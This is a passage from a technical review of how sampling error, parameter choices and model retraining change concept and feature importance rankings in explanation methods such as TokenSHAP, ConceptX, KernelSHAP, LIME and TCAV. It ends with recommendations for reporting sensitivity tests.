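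The holiday prompt shows how a small random sample can add noise. If the only random coalition is "Norway" alone, with a similarity of 0.2, the score for "holidays" rises from 0.13 to 0.43 and the score for "Norway" falls from 0.13 to −0.05, even though the two words have identical effects. The extra coalition changes the scores this much because each word's "without" average otherwise uses only one mandatory coalition.

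The test has two weaknesses as evidence about ranking. Cosine similarity can stay high when the order changes. For example, the score pairs (0.26, 0.24) and (0.24, 0.26) have a cosine similarity above 0.99. The paper also gives no separate formula for the true values. If they came from TokenSHAP's subtraction over all coalitions, the test measured agreement with near-Banzhaf scores rather than with Shapley values.

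TokenSHAP's printed algorithm also appears to contain an error, because it caps the number of coalitions at n and so would never add a random one. Horovicz and Goldshmidt repeated this line in the workshop version they published four months later. The ratio test must have used a different rule from the printed one, since its results changed with the ratio. ConceptX replaces n with the separate cap M.

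Some users may get leave-one-out rankings without choosing them. An adaptation of the TokenSHAP code for financial news, hosted on Hugging Face, has a default ratio of 0, which by the paper's definition means it evaluates only the mandatory coalitions.

### What the ConceptX experiments varied

Amara and colleagues compared language models, target texts, replacement strategies and embedding models. They did not report the ratio or cap they used and did not test other values.

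They repeated one experiment on three random samples of film-review sentences. In each sentence they removed the word with the highest score and measured the change in the predicted probability of its sentiment. The standard deviations below are the square roots of the published variances:

| Method | Mistral-7B: average change | Standard deviation | Gemma-3-4B: average change | Standard deviation |
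|---|---|---|---|---|
| TokenSHAP | 0.236 | 0.010 | 0.333 | 0.010 |
| ConceptX, removal | 0.247 | 0.005 | 0.281 | 0.009 |
| ConceptX, neutral replacement | 0.253 | 0.014 | 0.252 | 0.007 |

These figures measure how much the dataset average changes when the sentences change, not how much the scores for one sentence would change with a new draw of coalitions. They suggest that the small differences on Mistral are uncertain, while TokenSHAP's lead on Gemma is well above the variation between samples.

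The choice of embedding model made a difference in another experiment, which tried to stop harmful prompts from getting unsafe answers. Without a defence, 46.3% of these prompts got unsafe answers. Removing the word that ConceptX ranked highest reduced this to 24.2%, while removing a random word reduced it to 38.3%. The 24.2% figure came from the removal version of ConceptX with the smaller of two embedding models. With the same model, the neutral-replacement version did better when its target was the original response (28.1%) than when it was the aspect "harmful" (31.5%). With the larger model, the aspect target did better (26.2% against 28.0%).

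Experiments that remove one word also tend to favour leave-one-out rankings. In the holiday example, removing "holidays" changes the response, but removing "cheap" does not because "budget" remains. Amara and colleagues also ran the opposite test, keeping only the highest-ranked words. If only one word is kept, "cheap" preserves a similarity of 0.6 and "holidays" 0.2, so the Banzhaf ranking is better. The best ratio may therefore depend on how the analyst plans to use the scores.

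### Variation in the model's responses

Language models usually sample each token from a probability distribution, so the value of a coalition can change from one call to the next. Chen and Guo (2026), in *Shapley in Context*, measured how this affects rankings. They asked ChatGPT-5.2 to rate the risk described in companies' annual reports from 0 to 10, and treated the text under each risk heading as one feature. Each report had only six or seven headings, so they could evaluate every coalition, and any difference between their 30 runs came from the model's output.

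They measured how far each heading's rank in a single run was from its rank by average score, and averaged this distance over the runs. The table shows their results for Silicon Valley Bank. The last column gives the distances calculated on the assumption that each run orders the three middle headings at random.

| Risk heading | Average score | Average rank distance | Distance if the middle three were shuffled |
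|---|---|---|---|
| Credit | 4.04 | 0 | 0 |
| Market and liquidity | 2.75 | 0 | 0 |
| Operational | 1.02 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| Legal, compliance and regulatory | 1.01 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Strategic, reputational and other | 0.96 | 1.03 | 1.00 |
| General | 0.22 | 0 | 0 |

The first, second and last places never changed, but the order of the middle three varied about as much as if it had been shuffled at random. The published confidence intervals imply that each of these three scores had a standard deviation of about 0.2 between runs, far more than the gaps between their averages.

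The results for two other companies were similar. For Wells Fargo, the top three headings had average scores between 2.11 and 2.32 and average rank distances between 0.50 and 0.77. For Crocs, the top heading led by almost a full point and never changed rank. Chen and Guo consider small changes among close scores acceptable, which is reasonable if readers treat those headings as tied.

### Reusing or repeating responses

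Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik (2025) show in *llmSHAP* that random output can also stop Shapley values from adding up to the correct total if the analyst calls the model again each time the calculation uses a coalition's value. The calculation adds this value in some places and subtracts it in others, and these terms cancel only if the value is the same each time.

Storing one response per coalition solves this and reduces the number of calls from n × 2ⁿ to 2ⁿ, or from 10,240 to 1,024 for ten features. But the stored responses are still a single random draw, so a new set could give different scores. Naudot and colleagues warn that storing responses this way can make the model look less random than it is. Averaging several responses per coalition reduces the noise, and storing those averages also keeps the total consistent.

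ConceptX generates one response per coalition and uses it in every concept's score. Suppose randomness in the responses adds independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 to each similarity. In the holiday example, a score based on the four mandatory coalitions would then have a standard deviation of 0.058, compared with 0.025 for all 16 coalitions. Averaging four responses per coalition would halve both standard deviations.

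Naudot and colleagues also compared leave-one-out scores with full Shapley values for GPT-4.1 mini suggesting a diagnosis from a list of symptoms. Agreement between the two varied considerably with the number of symptoms. Shapley values from stored responses agreed more consistently with those from repeated calls.

For most of their experiments, Amara and colleagues used greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most probable next token. This removes deliberate randomness, but *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) notes that numerical and system-level effects can still make runs differ. With greedy decoding, the importance scores also reflect only one response per coalition. If the deployed model samples its answers, users may see responses for which other words in the prompt matter more.

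## When sampling error changes the order of concepts

Sampling error can reverse the order of two concepts when it is large compared with the gap between their scores. Concepts with well-separated scores may keep their order even with few samples, while those with close scores can need thousands. A full ranking needs more samples than a top-k set because more pairs have to be in the right order. Extra samples cannot prevent changes from retraining the model, and in one experiment retraining caused far more instability than sampling did.

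### The chance of a swap

Suppose the body of a jeep has a higher target score than the wheels, by a gap Δ. Each run estimates this gap with some sampling error. With enough draws, the error is approximately normal with a mean of zero, and its standard deviation is the standard error of the difference (SE). The concepts swap places if the error is below −Δ, so:

$$P(\text{swap})=\Phi\!\left(-\frac{\Delta}{\text{SE}}\right)$$

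If each score is the average of m independent draws, and a single draw has standard deviation s, each score has variance s²/m. The variances of independent scores add, which gives:

$$\text{SE}=s\sqrt{\frac{2}{m}}$$

If two concepts' scores differ by 0.02 and the standard deviation per draw is 0.2, 100 draws per concept give a standard error of 0.028 for the difference. The gap is then 0.71 standard errors, so the chance of a swap is 24%. Reducing that chance to 2.5% requires a gap of 1.96 standard errors, or about 770 draws per concept (2 × 0.2² × (1.96/0.02)²).

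| Draws per concept | Standard error | Chance of a swap | Chance that two runs disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.057 | 36% | 46% |
| 100 | 0.028 | 24% | 36% |
| 400 | 0.014 | 8% | 14% |
| 770 | 0.010 | 2.5% | 5% |
| 1,600 | 0.007 | 0.2% | 0.5% |

An analyst who doesn't know the true order can only check whether runs agree. Agreement between two runs is weak evidence that their order is correct. At 25 draws, two runs agree more than half of the time, even though each has a 36% chance of being wrong.

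Halving the gap quadruples the number of draws needed, so a gap of 0.01 would take about 3,100.

Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, tested the same formula on 1,325 pairs of correlated features from six datasets. Their noise came from differences between trained models. For gaps between 0.5 and 1 standard deviation of that noise, the formula predicted swaps in 22.7% of cases, and the observed rate was 22.9%. For gaps below 0.5, it predicted 40%, but the observed rate was only 18%. Some of the agreement arose because the predictions and the swap counts came from the same models.

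### Shared samples

Many methods use the same samples to score several concepts, so the errors in the scores are correlated. If r is the correlation between two concepts' contributions in a single draw, the standard error becomes:

$$\text{SE}=s\sqrt{\frac{2(1-r)}{m}}$$

A positive correlation between the errors in two scores makes a swap less likely, because the errors partly cancel when one score is subtracted from the other. At 100 draws, the chance of a swap is 24% with uncorrelated errors and 16% with r = 0.5, and about 385 draws reduce the latter to 2.5%. With r = −0.5, the chance at 100 draws is 28%, and reducing it to 2.5% takes about 1,150 draws.

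TCAV can produce positively correlated errors in the sensitivities to two concepts. If an analyst finds the directions for stripes and dots by subtracting the average activations of the same random pictures from each concept's average, any error in the random pictures' average affects both sensitivities equally and cancels in their difference.

For Shapley estimates, the fixed total tends to make the correlation negative. Caraker and colleagues show that if n scores are equally noisy and every pair has the same correlation, the variance of the difference between two scores is n/(n − 1) times what it would be for independent scores. The variance is twice as large with two concepts and 50% larger with three, but only about 5% larger with 20.

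Using the same random orderings to score every concept can still reduce computation. With 20 concepts, 770 independent draws per concept take about 31,000 model evaluations, at two per draw. With shared orderings, the analyst needs about 810 orderings, but these take only about 16,000 evaluations.

### Full rankings and top-k sets

Twenty concepts form 20 × 19/2 = 190 pairs, and a full ranking is correct only if all 190 are in the right order. The top-five set is correct if each of the true top five ranks above each of the other 15, which involves 75 pairs. The order within the top five, or among the other 15, does not matter.

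If the 20 scores are evenly spaced, 0.02 apart, with independent errors and the same per-draw deviation of 0.2, then at 770 draws per concept each of the 19 pairs of neighbours has a 2.5% chance of a swap. The whole ranking is then correct only about 61% of the time. The top-five set is correct about 97.5% of the time, because almost all of its errors come from swaps between the fifth and sixth concepts. The full ranking would need about 1,800 draws per concept to be equally reliable.

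Uneven gaps between concept scores can change this comparison. If the fifth and sixth concepts have nearly equal scores, the top-five set may be unstable even when the order of the first four is clear. Using a top-four or top-six set instead could then greatly reduce the number of samples needed.

Conti, Daka and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Alignment and Stability of Feature Importance Explanations via Weight of Evidence*, give a bound that does not assume normal errors. For independent scores with means μ and variances σ², it is:

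$$P(\text{top-}k\text{ set correct})\ge 1-\sum_{i\le k<j}\frac{\sigma_i^2+\sigma_j^2}{(\mu_i-\mu_j)^2}$$

The sum covers only pairs with one concept inside the set and one outside. The bound is very cautious. In the example with 770 draws, it guarantees only a 25% chance of the correct top five, while the normal calculation gives 97.5%.

### Testing a ranking

*Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings* (Goldwasser and Hooker, 2024) presents tests of how much of a ranking is reliable. The tests account for the possibility that a concept may have come first because of sampling error in its favour. When the runner-up is the hardest concept to rule out, the leader must be ahead by 1.96 standard errors for an error rate of 5%, compared with 1.64 in an ordinary one-sided test.

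The rank test works down the list:

1. Compare the top concept with every other concept.
2. If it passes every comparison, compare the second concept with every concept below it.
3. Continue until a concept fails a comparison, and report the number of ranks verified before that point.

If the allowed error rate is α, the verified ranks are all correct with probability at least 1 − α. The set test gives the same guarantee for a top-k set whose size the analyst chose in advance. Every concept in the set must pass a comparison with every concept outside it.

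For example, a jeep's front window might score 0.49, its body 0.31, its wheels 0.24 and the road 0.02, each with an independent standard error of 0.03. The standard error of a difference is then 0.042. The window leads the body by 4.2 standard errors, but the body leads the wheels by only 1.6. At α = 0.05, the rank test therefore verifies the window's first place and stops. The set test verifies the top three, because the wheels, the lowest-scoring of the three, lead the road by 5.2 standard errors.

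Neither test needs a correction for the number of comparisons, because a concept passes only if its weakest comparison passes. An older method by Neuhof and Benjamini corrects for all pairs. With 20 concepts, which form 190 pairs, and a 5% error rate, its strictest comparison would need a p-value below 0.05/190, or 0.026%. On a German credit dataset, Goldwasser and Hooker's test generally verified more ranks than the older method.

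Their formula for the required sample size gives the same 770 draws for the earlier example. With that many draws, the true gap equals the test's threshold of 1.96 standard errors, so the estimated gap would fall below the threshold, and the test would fail to confirm the order, in about half of all runs. Confirming the order in 90% of runs would take about 2,100 draws per concept.

#### Results of the tests

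Goldwasser and Hooker explained neural-network predictions on five tabular datasets with 12 to 30 features. They ran two Shapley estimators 50 times per input on 30 inputs from each dataset. One estimator was KernelSHAP, and the other drew random orderings separately for each feature. They treated the most common ranking as the correct one. For every combination of dataset, estimator, test and allowed error rate (α), no input's error rate exceeded α. At α = 0.05, the highest was 4%.

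A run that verified nothing counted as correct, so a test could keep its error rate low by verifying very little. On the German credit data, the rank test at α = 0.05 could not verify even the top feature for more than a quarter of the inputs.

Analysts can't safely keep adding samples and repeating an ordinary test until it passes, because each attempt is another chance of a false result. Goldwasser and Hooker offer two alternatives. SPRT-SHAP uses KernelSHAP with a stricter test that remains valid when repeated. StableSHAP uses separate orderings for each feature. When a comparison between two features fails, StableSHAP discards their samples and draws a new set, whose size depends on the observed gap and noise.

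SPRT-SHAP found it much harder to verify an order than a set. With up to 50,000 samples, it verified top-five sets on all five datasets at both error rates tested, 10% and 20%, but verified the order of the top five in only one of those ten cases. StableSHAP verified both the sets and the orders in all ten, with error rates within the limits. These results include only inputs on which an algorithm finished successfully in at least 90% of runs, so they do not measure how often it would succeed on a typical input.

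The tests assume that the scores are independent, but KernelSHAP scores are not. This probably mattered little with 12 to 30 features. If the scores were equally noisy, their fixed total would raise the standard error of a difference by only 2% to 4%. With three concepts, the increase would be 22%, and the test could verify a false order too often. An analyst with so few concepts can avoid the problem by evaluating every coalition.

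### When the number of selected concepts changes

Some explanations show however many concepts are needed to cover a chosen share of the total importance. Sampling error can then change the length of the list as well as its order. Conti and colleagues give a condition for a stable length. Let τ be the chosen share and K the number of concepts selected using the mean scores, scaled to add up to 1. The condition requires a margin δ on both sides of the cutoff:

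$$\sum_{i=1}^{K}\mu_i\ge\tau+\delta,\qquad \sum_{i=1}^{K-1}\mu_i\le\tau-\delta$$

If the variances of the first K scores add up to no more than εδ²/2, a run selects K concepts with probability at least 1 − ε.

Suppose four concepts have mean scores of 0.40, 0.30, 0.20 and 0.10, and the explanation must cover 80% of the total. The first two cover 70% and the first three cover 90%, so K is 3 and the margin is 0.10. With a per-draw deviation of 0.2, the condition guarantees a stable length 95% of the time at 480 draws. If the target were 69%, two concepts would be enough, but the margin would be only 0.01 and the condition would require 32,000 draws.

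The proof assumes that the scores are independent and always add up to 1, which is impossible if they vary. The variance condition can still work when the scores are negatively correlated, and a fixed total tends to make them so. The proof also adds up the concepts' scores in the order of their means, whereas each run sorts the concepts by its own scores, so a stable length also requires the leading concepts to stay the same.

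In experiments with a target of 80%, Conti and colleagues checked whether repeated runs selected the same features as the average of all the runs. They tested 50 inputs from each of four datasets. SHAP selected the same set in every run for 50, 25, 41 and 50 inputs, while LIME did so for only 5, 11, 0 and 5. When they increased LIME's sample from 100 to 5,000 on one of these datasets, the selected set became more repeatable, and there were far fewer inputs for which no run matched the average.

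### When small samples are enough

Small samples can give a stable ranking when the scores are far enough apart. In *φ-Table*, Kim, Choi and colleagues (2025) ranked features by their average absolute SHAP value over 50, 100 or 300 observations and compared each ranking with a reference based on up to 600 observations. They used random forests on seven datasets, with 20 random splits of each.

The rankings were already close to the reference at 50 observations. The least stable dataset, on air quality, had an average top-five overlap of 0.92 and a Spearman correlation of 0.96. At 300 observations, these figures were 0.94 and 0.98. On the other six datasets, the overlap at 50 observations was at least 0.97 and the correlation at least 0.99.

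Two of the datasets had no more than five usable features, so their top-five overlap had to be 1. The top five can also change in individual runs even when the average overlap is high. An overlap of 0.92 means that samples of 50 missed, on average, 0.4 of the reference's top five features. The published mean and standard deviation are consistent with one feature changing in eight of the 20 splits.

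Large gaps between scores may explain much of the stability. In an example using California housing data, the top five features scored 0.534, 0.194, 0.141, 0.099 and 0.081, so only a very large sampling error would displace the first. The test also varied the number of observations, not the number of coalitions used to explain each one. This makes it better evidence about how many images a class-level ranking needs than about how many samples are enough to explain one image.

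### Retraining the model

More samples bring the estimated order of concepts closer to the order that exact scores would give for a particular model. They do not remove the order's dependence on k or make two separately trained models rely on the same concepts. For instance, wheels and bodies usually appear together in photographs of jeeps, so one network might learn to rely more on the wheels and another on the body. Even exact scores would then rank the two concepts differently for each network.

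Caraker and colleagues used a breast-cancer dataset with 30 features, which form 435 pairs, to compare the effects of retraining and sampling error. They first ran KernelSHAP 20 times on one fixed neural network with different background examples. They then trained 20 networks with different random seeds. They counted a pair as unstable if its order flipped in more than 10% of cases.

| What varied | Unstable pairs, of 435 | Average flip rate |
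|---|---|---|
| 50 background examples, one network | 47 (11%) | 3% |
| 200 background examples, one network | 18 (4%) | 2% |
| 20 trained networks | 380 (87%) | 28% |

The fall from 47 to 18 is roughly what the swap formula predicts. A pair has a flip rate above 10% when its gap is less than 1.28 standard errors. Quadrupling the number of examples halves the standard error, which would roughly halve the number of unstable pairs if small gaps were evenly spread.

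Retraining the network made about eight times as many pairs unstable as sampling 50 background examples did. The order of "worst perimeter" and "worst area", two closely related measurements of tumour size, never changed when only the background changed, but it differed between networks in 40% of cases.

The figure of 380 may overstate the effect of retraining alone because, according to the paper's general description of its experiments, each seed also changed the split between training and test data. In a separate test with XGBoost, which combines many decision trees, 162 pairs were unstable when the split varied and 102 when it was fixed. Those scores came from TreeSHAP, which calculates SHAP values for tree models without sampling coalitions, so the 102 unstable pairs are strong evidence that retraining can reorder features even without that source of noise.

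Caraker and colleagues also prove that if equally good models order two features differently, no ranking can match every model, stay the same after retraining and place every feature above or below every other all at once. If half of the models rank one feature higher and half rank the other higher, any fixed order contradicts half of them.

The researchers recommend averaging the scores over at least 25 models and reporting ties between features that remain indistinguishable. Averaging over 25 models may not be enough for features with similar scores. For the perimeter and area measurements, the flip rate was 45% with both single XGBoost models and averages of ten, and 30% with averages of 25. It reached zero with averages of 50, but the researchers had trained only 50 models, so every average of 50 distinct models would be identical.

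## What the cases share and how to report a sensitivity test

All six methods have at least one setting that changes the quantity they estimate. All except the basic form of L-Shapley also have a sample count, and raising it reduces random error. A good sensitivity test varies both kinds of setting, repeats each explanation with new random seeds, and compares the results with exact scores or scores from a much larger sample. The published tests usually do only part of this. For CONE-SHAP, a full test can take as few as 1,024 model evaluations per segment, because an analyst can store the model's outputs and reuse them for every combination of M and k.

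### The six methods compared

| Method | Reduces random error | Changes the target quantity | What researchers measured | Repeats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CONE-SHAP | Draws (M) | Neighbours per draw (k), choice of neighbourhood | Accuracy after adding or removing concepts | None reported |
| L-Shapley | Nothing to average in the basic form | Radius (r) | Fall in log-odds after masking the top words | None needed |
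| KernelSHAP | Sampled coalitions, random background examples | Condensed background, filler, fixed lists of coalitions | Agreement between runs, error against exact scores | Usually 5 to 50 runs per input |
| LIME | Perturbed samples | Kernel width, distance formula, filler | Agreement between runs | 5 to 200 runs per input |
| TCAV | Runs (s) | Random examples per run (N), source of the examples | Variance of the direction and the score | 50 directions per setting, ten times over |
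| ConceptX | Repeated draws at a fixed ratio, responses per coalition | Sampling ratio, replacement words, target text | Change in sentiment or safety after removing a word | Three samples of sentences |

Readers cannot use the table to rank the methods by stability, because the repeats measure different things. Researchers reran KernelSHAP and LIME on the same inputs, while Wenkmann and Garreau drew new random examples for TCAV. *Concept-Level Explainability for Auditing & Steering LLM Responses* used different film-review sentences for its three repeats. Chen and colleagues had no random error to measure in L-Shapley, but they tested only one radius.

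Some settings belong in both columns. A larger N in TCAV makes a concept's direction less noisy, but Schnoor and colleagues showed that it can also shift the average score. The sampling ratio in ConceptX has both effects too. So does the number of samples in LIME, because of LIME's default penalty.

The methods also lack a common unit for measuring computation. CONE-SHAP, KernelSHAP and LIME use most of their computing time to run the model on altered inputs. TCAV runs the model once on each picture and then trains classifiers. When Wenkmann and Garreau divided a fixed supply of pictures among twice as many runs, the computing time rose by a factor of about 1.5. Each evaluation in ConceptX requires a language model to generate a whole response, which takes far longer than classifying an image.

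*Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* (Conti, Parafita and Brando, 2026) compared SHAP and LIME on more equal terms. Both methods used the same background data and number of samples, and each ran 50 times on 50 inputs from each of four tabular datasets. The paper then counted how many features at the top of each ranking had clearly separate scores. With a random forest as the model, SHAP did at least as well as LIME on 74% to 100% of inputs, depending on the dataset, while LIME did at least as well as SHAP on 0% to 36%. On two datasets, the sample was large enough to make SHAP's scores almost identical in every run. An image with many concepts has far more coalitions, so the same sample might not be enough.

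The number of repeats limits what any of these tests can detect. If two concepts keep the same order in all of 20 runs, the true swap rate could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. With the same result, it could be as high as 45% after five runs and 6% after 50. Having few repeats also makes estimates of the spread uncertain. For normally distributed scores, a standard deviation has a typical error of about 16% when estimated from 20 runs and about 35% when estimated from five.

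### What a report should contain

A reader needs enough detail to repeat the test and to tell random error from a change in the target quantity:

1. State the exact estimator and its target quantity, including the filler, the distance formula and any penalty. The name of a setting is not enough. A kernel width of 0.25 gives very different weights under two of the distance formulas for LIME, and the CONE-SHAP paper leaves it unclear whether k includes the scored segment.
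2. Give the budget in model evaluations. Sample counts can mislead, because one CONE-SHAP draw takes 4 evaluations at k = 1 and 1,024 at k = 9. For TCAV, give the number of pictures and trained classifiers as well.
3. Test values on both sides of the chosen one. Li and colleagues stopped at the value they chose, k = 5. If the chosen value is already the minimum, as with M = 1, test several larger ones.
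4. Repeat every setting with new seeds on the same inputs, keeping the model and the concepts fixed. Otherwise, differences between inputs mix with sampling error.
5. Report the spread of each concept's score. If three concepts have a standard deviation of 0.01 and a fourth has 0.13, the average of 0.04 describes none of them.
6. Report how often each pair of concepts changes order, or the overlap of the top-k sets if readers will use only the top few. The spread alone does not settle this, because the order also depends on the gap between the scores and on whether their errors move together.
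7. Compare the scores with a reference from full enumeration or a much larger budget. The reference must also remove the restriction under test. A thousand draws at k = 5 would show only what CONE-SHAP approaches at k = 5.

A sensitivity test should report variation from sampling, the choice of inputs and model training separately, because each has a different remedy. Drawing more samples reduces only sampling error. Using more images makes a class score more representative, and explaining several trained models shows whether a ranking depends on a particular model.

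An analyst can separate sampling from input choice by running the explanation R times on each image and averaging the R scores. The variance of these averages between images is then:

$$s^2_{\text{between}}=\sigma^2_{\text{input}}+\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{sampling}}}{R}$$

Suppose the wheels' score has a standard deviation of 0.14 across images with one run per image, and 0.10 across repeated runs on the same image. Real differences between images then have a standard deviation of √(0.14² − 0.10²), or about 0.10. Sampling accounts for about half of the variance, but readers can't tell this if the paper reports only the 0.14.

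The same approach works for testing sensitivity to training. The analyst explains the same images with several models of similar accuracy, using enough samples to make the sampling error small. If training several models would take too much computation, the analyst should state in the report that it covers only one model.

### A sample design for CONE-SHAP

The published test did not cross M with k. Testing each value of k at several values of M would show how much of the improvement with k came from lower noise and how much from a different target.

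The design below assumes that each segment has nine neighbours. It tests two smaller values of k and the full neighbourhood, with 20 seeds per image for each of the six settings that involve random draws. The compute figures come from the formula M × 2^(k+1), and dashes mark results the analyst would measure.

| M | k | Evaluations per segment | Mean score of each concept | Standard deviation of each concept | Pairs that differ from the reference order | Average gap from the reference |
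|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 16 | – | – | – | – |
| 5 | 3 | 80 | – | – | – | – |
| 25 | 3 | 400 | – | – | – | – |
| 1 | 5 | 64 | – | – | – | – |
| 5 | 5 | 320 | – | – | – | – |
| 25 | 5 | 1,600 | – | – | – | – |
| 1 | 9 | 1,024 | – | 0 | Reference | Reference |

At k = 9, every draw contains the whole neighbourhood, so the spread is zero by design.

If k stays the same, raising M from 1 to 25 should divide the standard deviation by five. If it falls by much less, something else is varying between runs. A likely cause is K-means, the clustering method Li and colleagues used to form concepts, because it usually starts from random positions. Different clusters change which segments count as semantic neighbours, so the analyst should fix the clusters for this test and study their effect separately.

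Comparing k = 3, 5 and 9 at M = 25 then shows how k changes the target, with little noise in the comparison.

Running each row from scratch with 20 seeds would take 50,624 evaluations per segment, but the analyst can do the same test with 1,024. There are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 ways to hide or show a segment and its nine neighbours, and every draw at every k uses outputs from this set. After evaluating all of them once, the analyst can simulate any number of draws without running the model again. The exact spread at M = 1 and k = 5 is also easy to calculate, because there are only 126 ways to draw five neighbours from nine.

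For an image with 145 segments, this comes to 148,480 evaluations, 16 times as many as an ordinary explanation at M = 1 and k = 5. The number of evaluations rises quickly with neighbourhood size, reaching 65,536 per segment with 15 neighbours. For larger neighbourhoods, the analyst could instead use random orderings of the whole neighbourhood as the reference. Two thousand orderings take 4,000 evaluations per segment. If the segment's contribution is equally likely to be 0 or 1.0, its average over these orderings has a standard error of 0.011.

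The k = 9 reference still leaves out interactions with segments outside the neighbourhood. The analyst could check these for a few segments of interest by sampling orderings of all the segments in the image. The analyst should also calculate results separately for single images and whole classes, since averaging over a class removes much of the noise.

### Existing guidance

*Unifying VXAI* (2025), a broad review of ways to evaluate explanations, examined 1,459 papers and included 362 that proposed a metric or a variant of one. DFKI, a German AI research centre, hosts the accompanying catalogue. The catalogue's entry on sensitivity to settings describes comparing either explanations of the same input or a performance measure, such as fidelity, across different settings. Another approach is to adjust a setting gradually until the explanations stop changing, then choose a value from this stable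 region.

The entry does not separate settings that reduce noise from those that change the target, so a region that looks stable can be misleading. In the earlier example of a jeep with four wheels, k = 1 and k = 2 give identical scores, but the order changes at k = 3. Bansal, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020), in *SAM*, found a similar case with a method that slides a blank square across an image and records the change in the prediction. For a tennis ball 84 pixels across, squares of 5, 17 and 29 pixels all gave blank maps because they were too small to affect the prediction much.

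Bansal and colleagues also ran one of the larger tests of settings, using 1,735 images and four image classifiers. They usually changed one setting at a time and compared the result with the default. For LIME, they tried five seeds and compared 500 samples with 1,000. They measured how each setting affected the insertion score, which tracks the model's confidence as the highest-scoring pixels are added back to a blank image. Changing the number of segments shifted the average insertion score 130.5 times as much as changing the seed did.

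That ratio greatly understates how much the seed matters for a single image, because the researchers averaged the insertion scores over all the images before comparing settings. If seed errors are independent between images, averaging over 1,735 images divides them by about 42, but it does not shrink any effect of the segment count that all the images share. The ratio for one image could therefore be nearer 3 than 130, although the effect of the segment count also varies between images. Bansal and colleagues also warn that averages over a dataset can hide the sensitivity of individual explanations. Their tests cover both seeds and settings, but do not compare LIME's scores with exact or very large-sample results.

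*Saliency Cards* (Boggust, Suresh and colleagues, 2022) proposed a standard summary for methods that highlight the important parts of an input. Its ten attributes come from 25 papers on methods and 33 evaluations. They include whether a method gives the same result every time, how much it depends on its settings, and how much computation it takes. A card describes these three in words, but gives test results for others, such as sensitivity to changes in the input or the model. A card can therefore note that LIME is random without reporting how often two concepts swap places.

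The researchers interviewed nine people, who disagreed about whether randomness was a drawback. A radiologist worried that small changes in the highlighted area could affect a diagnosis. A developer of explanation methods wanted to see the variation because it might reveal several sufficient reasons for a prediction. Reporting how much the results vary would help both of them, whereas fixing the seed would hide the variation.

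*We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) takes the idea further with a card that describes a particular explanation. In one example, a doctor uses SHAP to examine a prediction of heart disease. The card shows the SHAP values of the 50 most similar patients, a range for how much the prediction changes when a feature such as age is varied, and the conclusions the doctor can draw. It covers variation between inputs, but not between repeated runs for the same patient.

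In *Consolidating Explanation Stability Metrics*, Bogaert, Descampe and Standaert (2025) recommend measuring variation from model training by correlating each model's explanation with the average explanation. They trained 200 versions of a French language model to distinguish news from opinion and kept 100 with no significant difference in accuracy. To avoid comparing an explanation with an average that included it, they repeatedly calculated the average from 90% of the models and compared it with the explanations from the other 10%.

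They then converted each correlation ρ to F = arctanh(ρ), which makes the values closer to normally distributed. With m models, an average F̄ and a standard deviation σ̂, the confidence interval for the average correlation is:

$$\left[\tanh\!\left(\bar F-\frac{2\hat\sigma}{\sqrt m}\right),\ \tanh\!\left(\bar F+\frac{2\hat\sigma}{\sqrt m}\right)\right]$$

This interval shows how precisely the analyst knows the average, not how much the explanations vary. If F̄ is 1.1, σ̂ is 0.5 and there are 100 models, the interval runs from 0.76 to 0.83, but the correlations for individual models would mostly fall between 0.10 and 0.97. A report should give both ranges.

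Correlation also stays the same when every score rises by 0.2 or doubles, so Bogaert and colleagues add a box plot of each word's scores. For one text, they kept the seven highest-scoring words from the explanation of each of 100 models. When training changed only the final classification layer, these lists contained just ten different words in total. When training changed the whole model, they contained most of the words in the text. An analyst could use the same measures for sampling error by explaining one model with 100 different seeds.

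### The cost of a full sweep

Testing every combination of settings can take too much computation. Five settings with four values each form 1,024 combinations, whereas changing one setting at a time from a default requires only 16. *Taming Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Data Attribution* (2025) studies methods that score training examples, and evaluating each setting involved 50 separately retrained models. The paper varied one or two settings at a time and kept the others fixed.

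For concept scores, it makes sense to cross a setting that reduces noise with one that changes the target, and to test most other settings one at a time. Much of this work needs no new model evaluations:

- In LIME, one stored set of outputs is enough for every kernel width.
- In TCAV, the analyst can store the activations and gradients once and train many classifiers on different subsets of the random examples.
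- In ConceptX, a full set of stored responses is enough to test every sampling ratio.

Changing the filler, the segmentation or the model does require new evaluations. The analyst should also be careful when drawing repeated samples from a limited set of stored outputs. Two random samples of 1,000 from the same 2,000 outputs share about 500, so they will agree more closely than independent samples would.

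The test also doesn't have to include every input. Suppose an analyst plans to explain 10,000 images with CONE-SHAP at M = 1 and k = 5, which would take 92.8 million evaluations. The full sample design on 20 of those images would add about 3 million, or 3%. A small test can miss unusual images, so the analyst should choose the 20 at random and report the worst results as well as the average. The analyst may also need to repeat the test for a new model.

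### Stable but wrong explanations

A method can achieve perfect stability by giving the same wrong answer every time. Recent stability metrics confirm this objection. Conti and colleagues compare the distributions p and q of two features' scores over repeated runs, using the distance:

$$d(p,q)=1-\frac{\int\min(p,q)}{\int\max(p,q)}$$

The distance is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they do not overlap. A ranking's k-stability is the largest number of top features for which every pair has a distance above a threshold, which was 0.9 in the experiments. For two normally distributed scores with the same spread, a distance of 0.9 means that their averages are 2.7 standard deviations apart. If their errors are independent, the two features would swap places in about 3% of single runs.

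Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?*, propose the Explanation Reliability Index (ERI):

$$\text{ERI}=\frac{1}{1+\Delta}$$

Here Δ is the average change in an explanation after a small change such as noise in the input, a duplicated feature, a model update or a shift in the data. Each type of change has its own score, which makes it easier to find the source of a problem, but none of the scores isolates the effect of rerunning a method on an unchanged input.

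Two hypothetical explainers produce scores that depend on neither the jeep nor the model. One always gives the road 0.60, the window 0.30 and the wheels 0.10. The other always gives each of the three 0.33.

| Metric | Always 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10 | Always 0.33 for each |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation with the average explanation | 1, the maximum | Undefined |
| k-stability | 3, the maximum | No concepts separated |
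| ERI | 1, the maximum | 1, the maximum |

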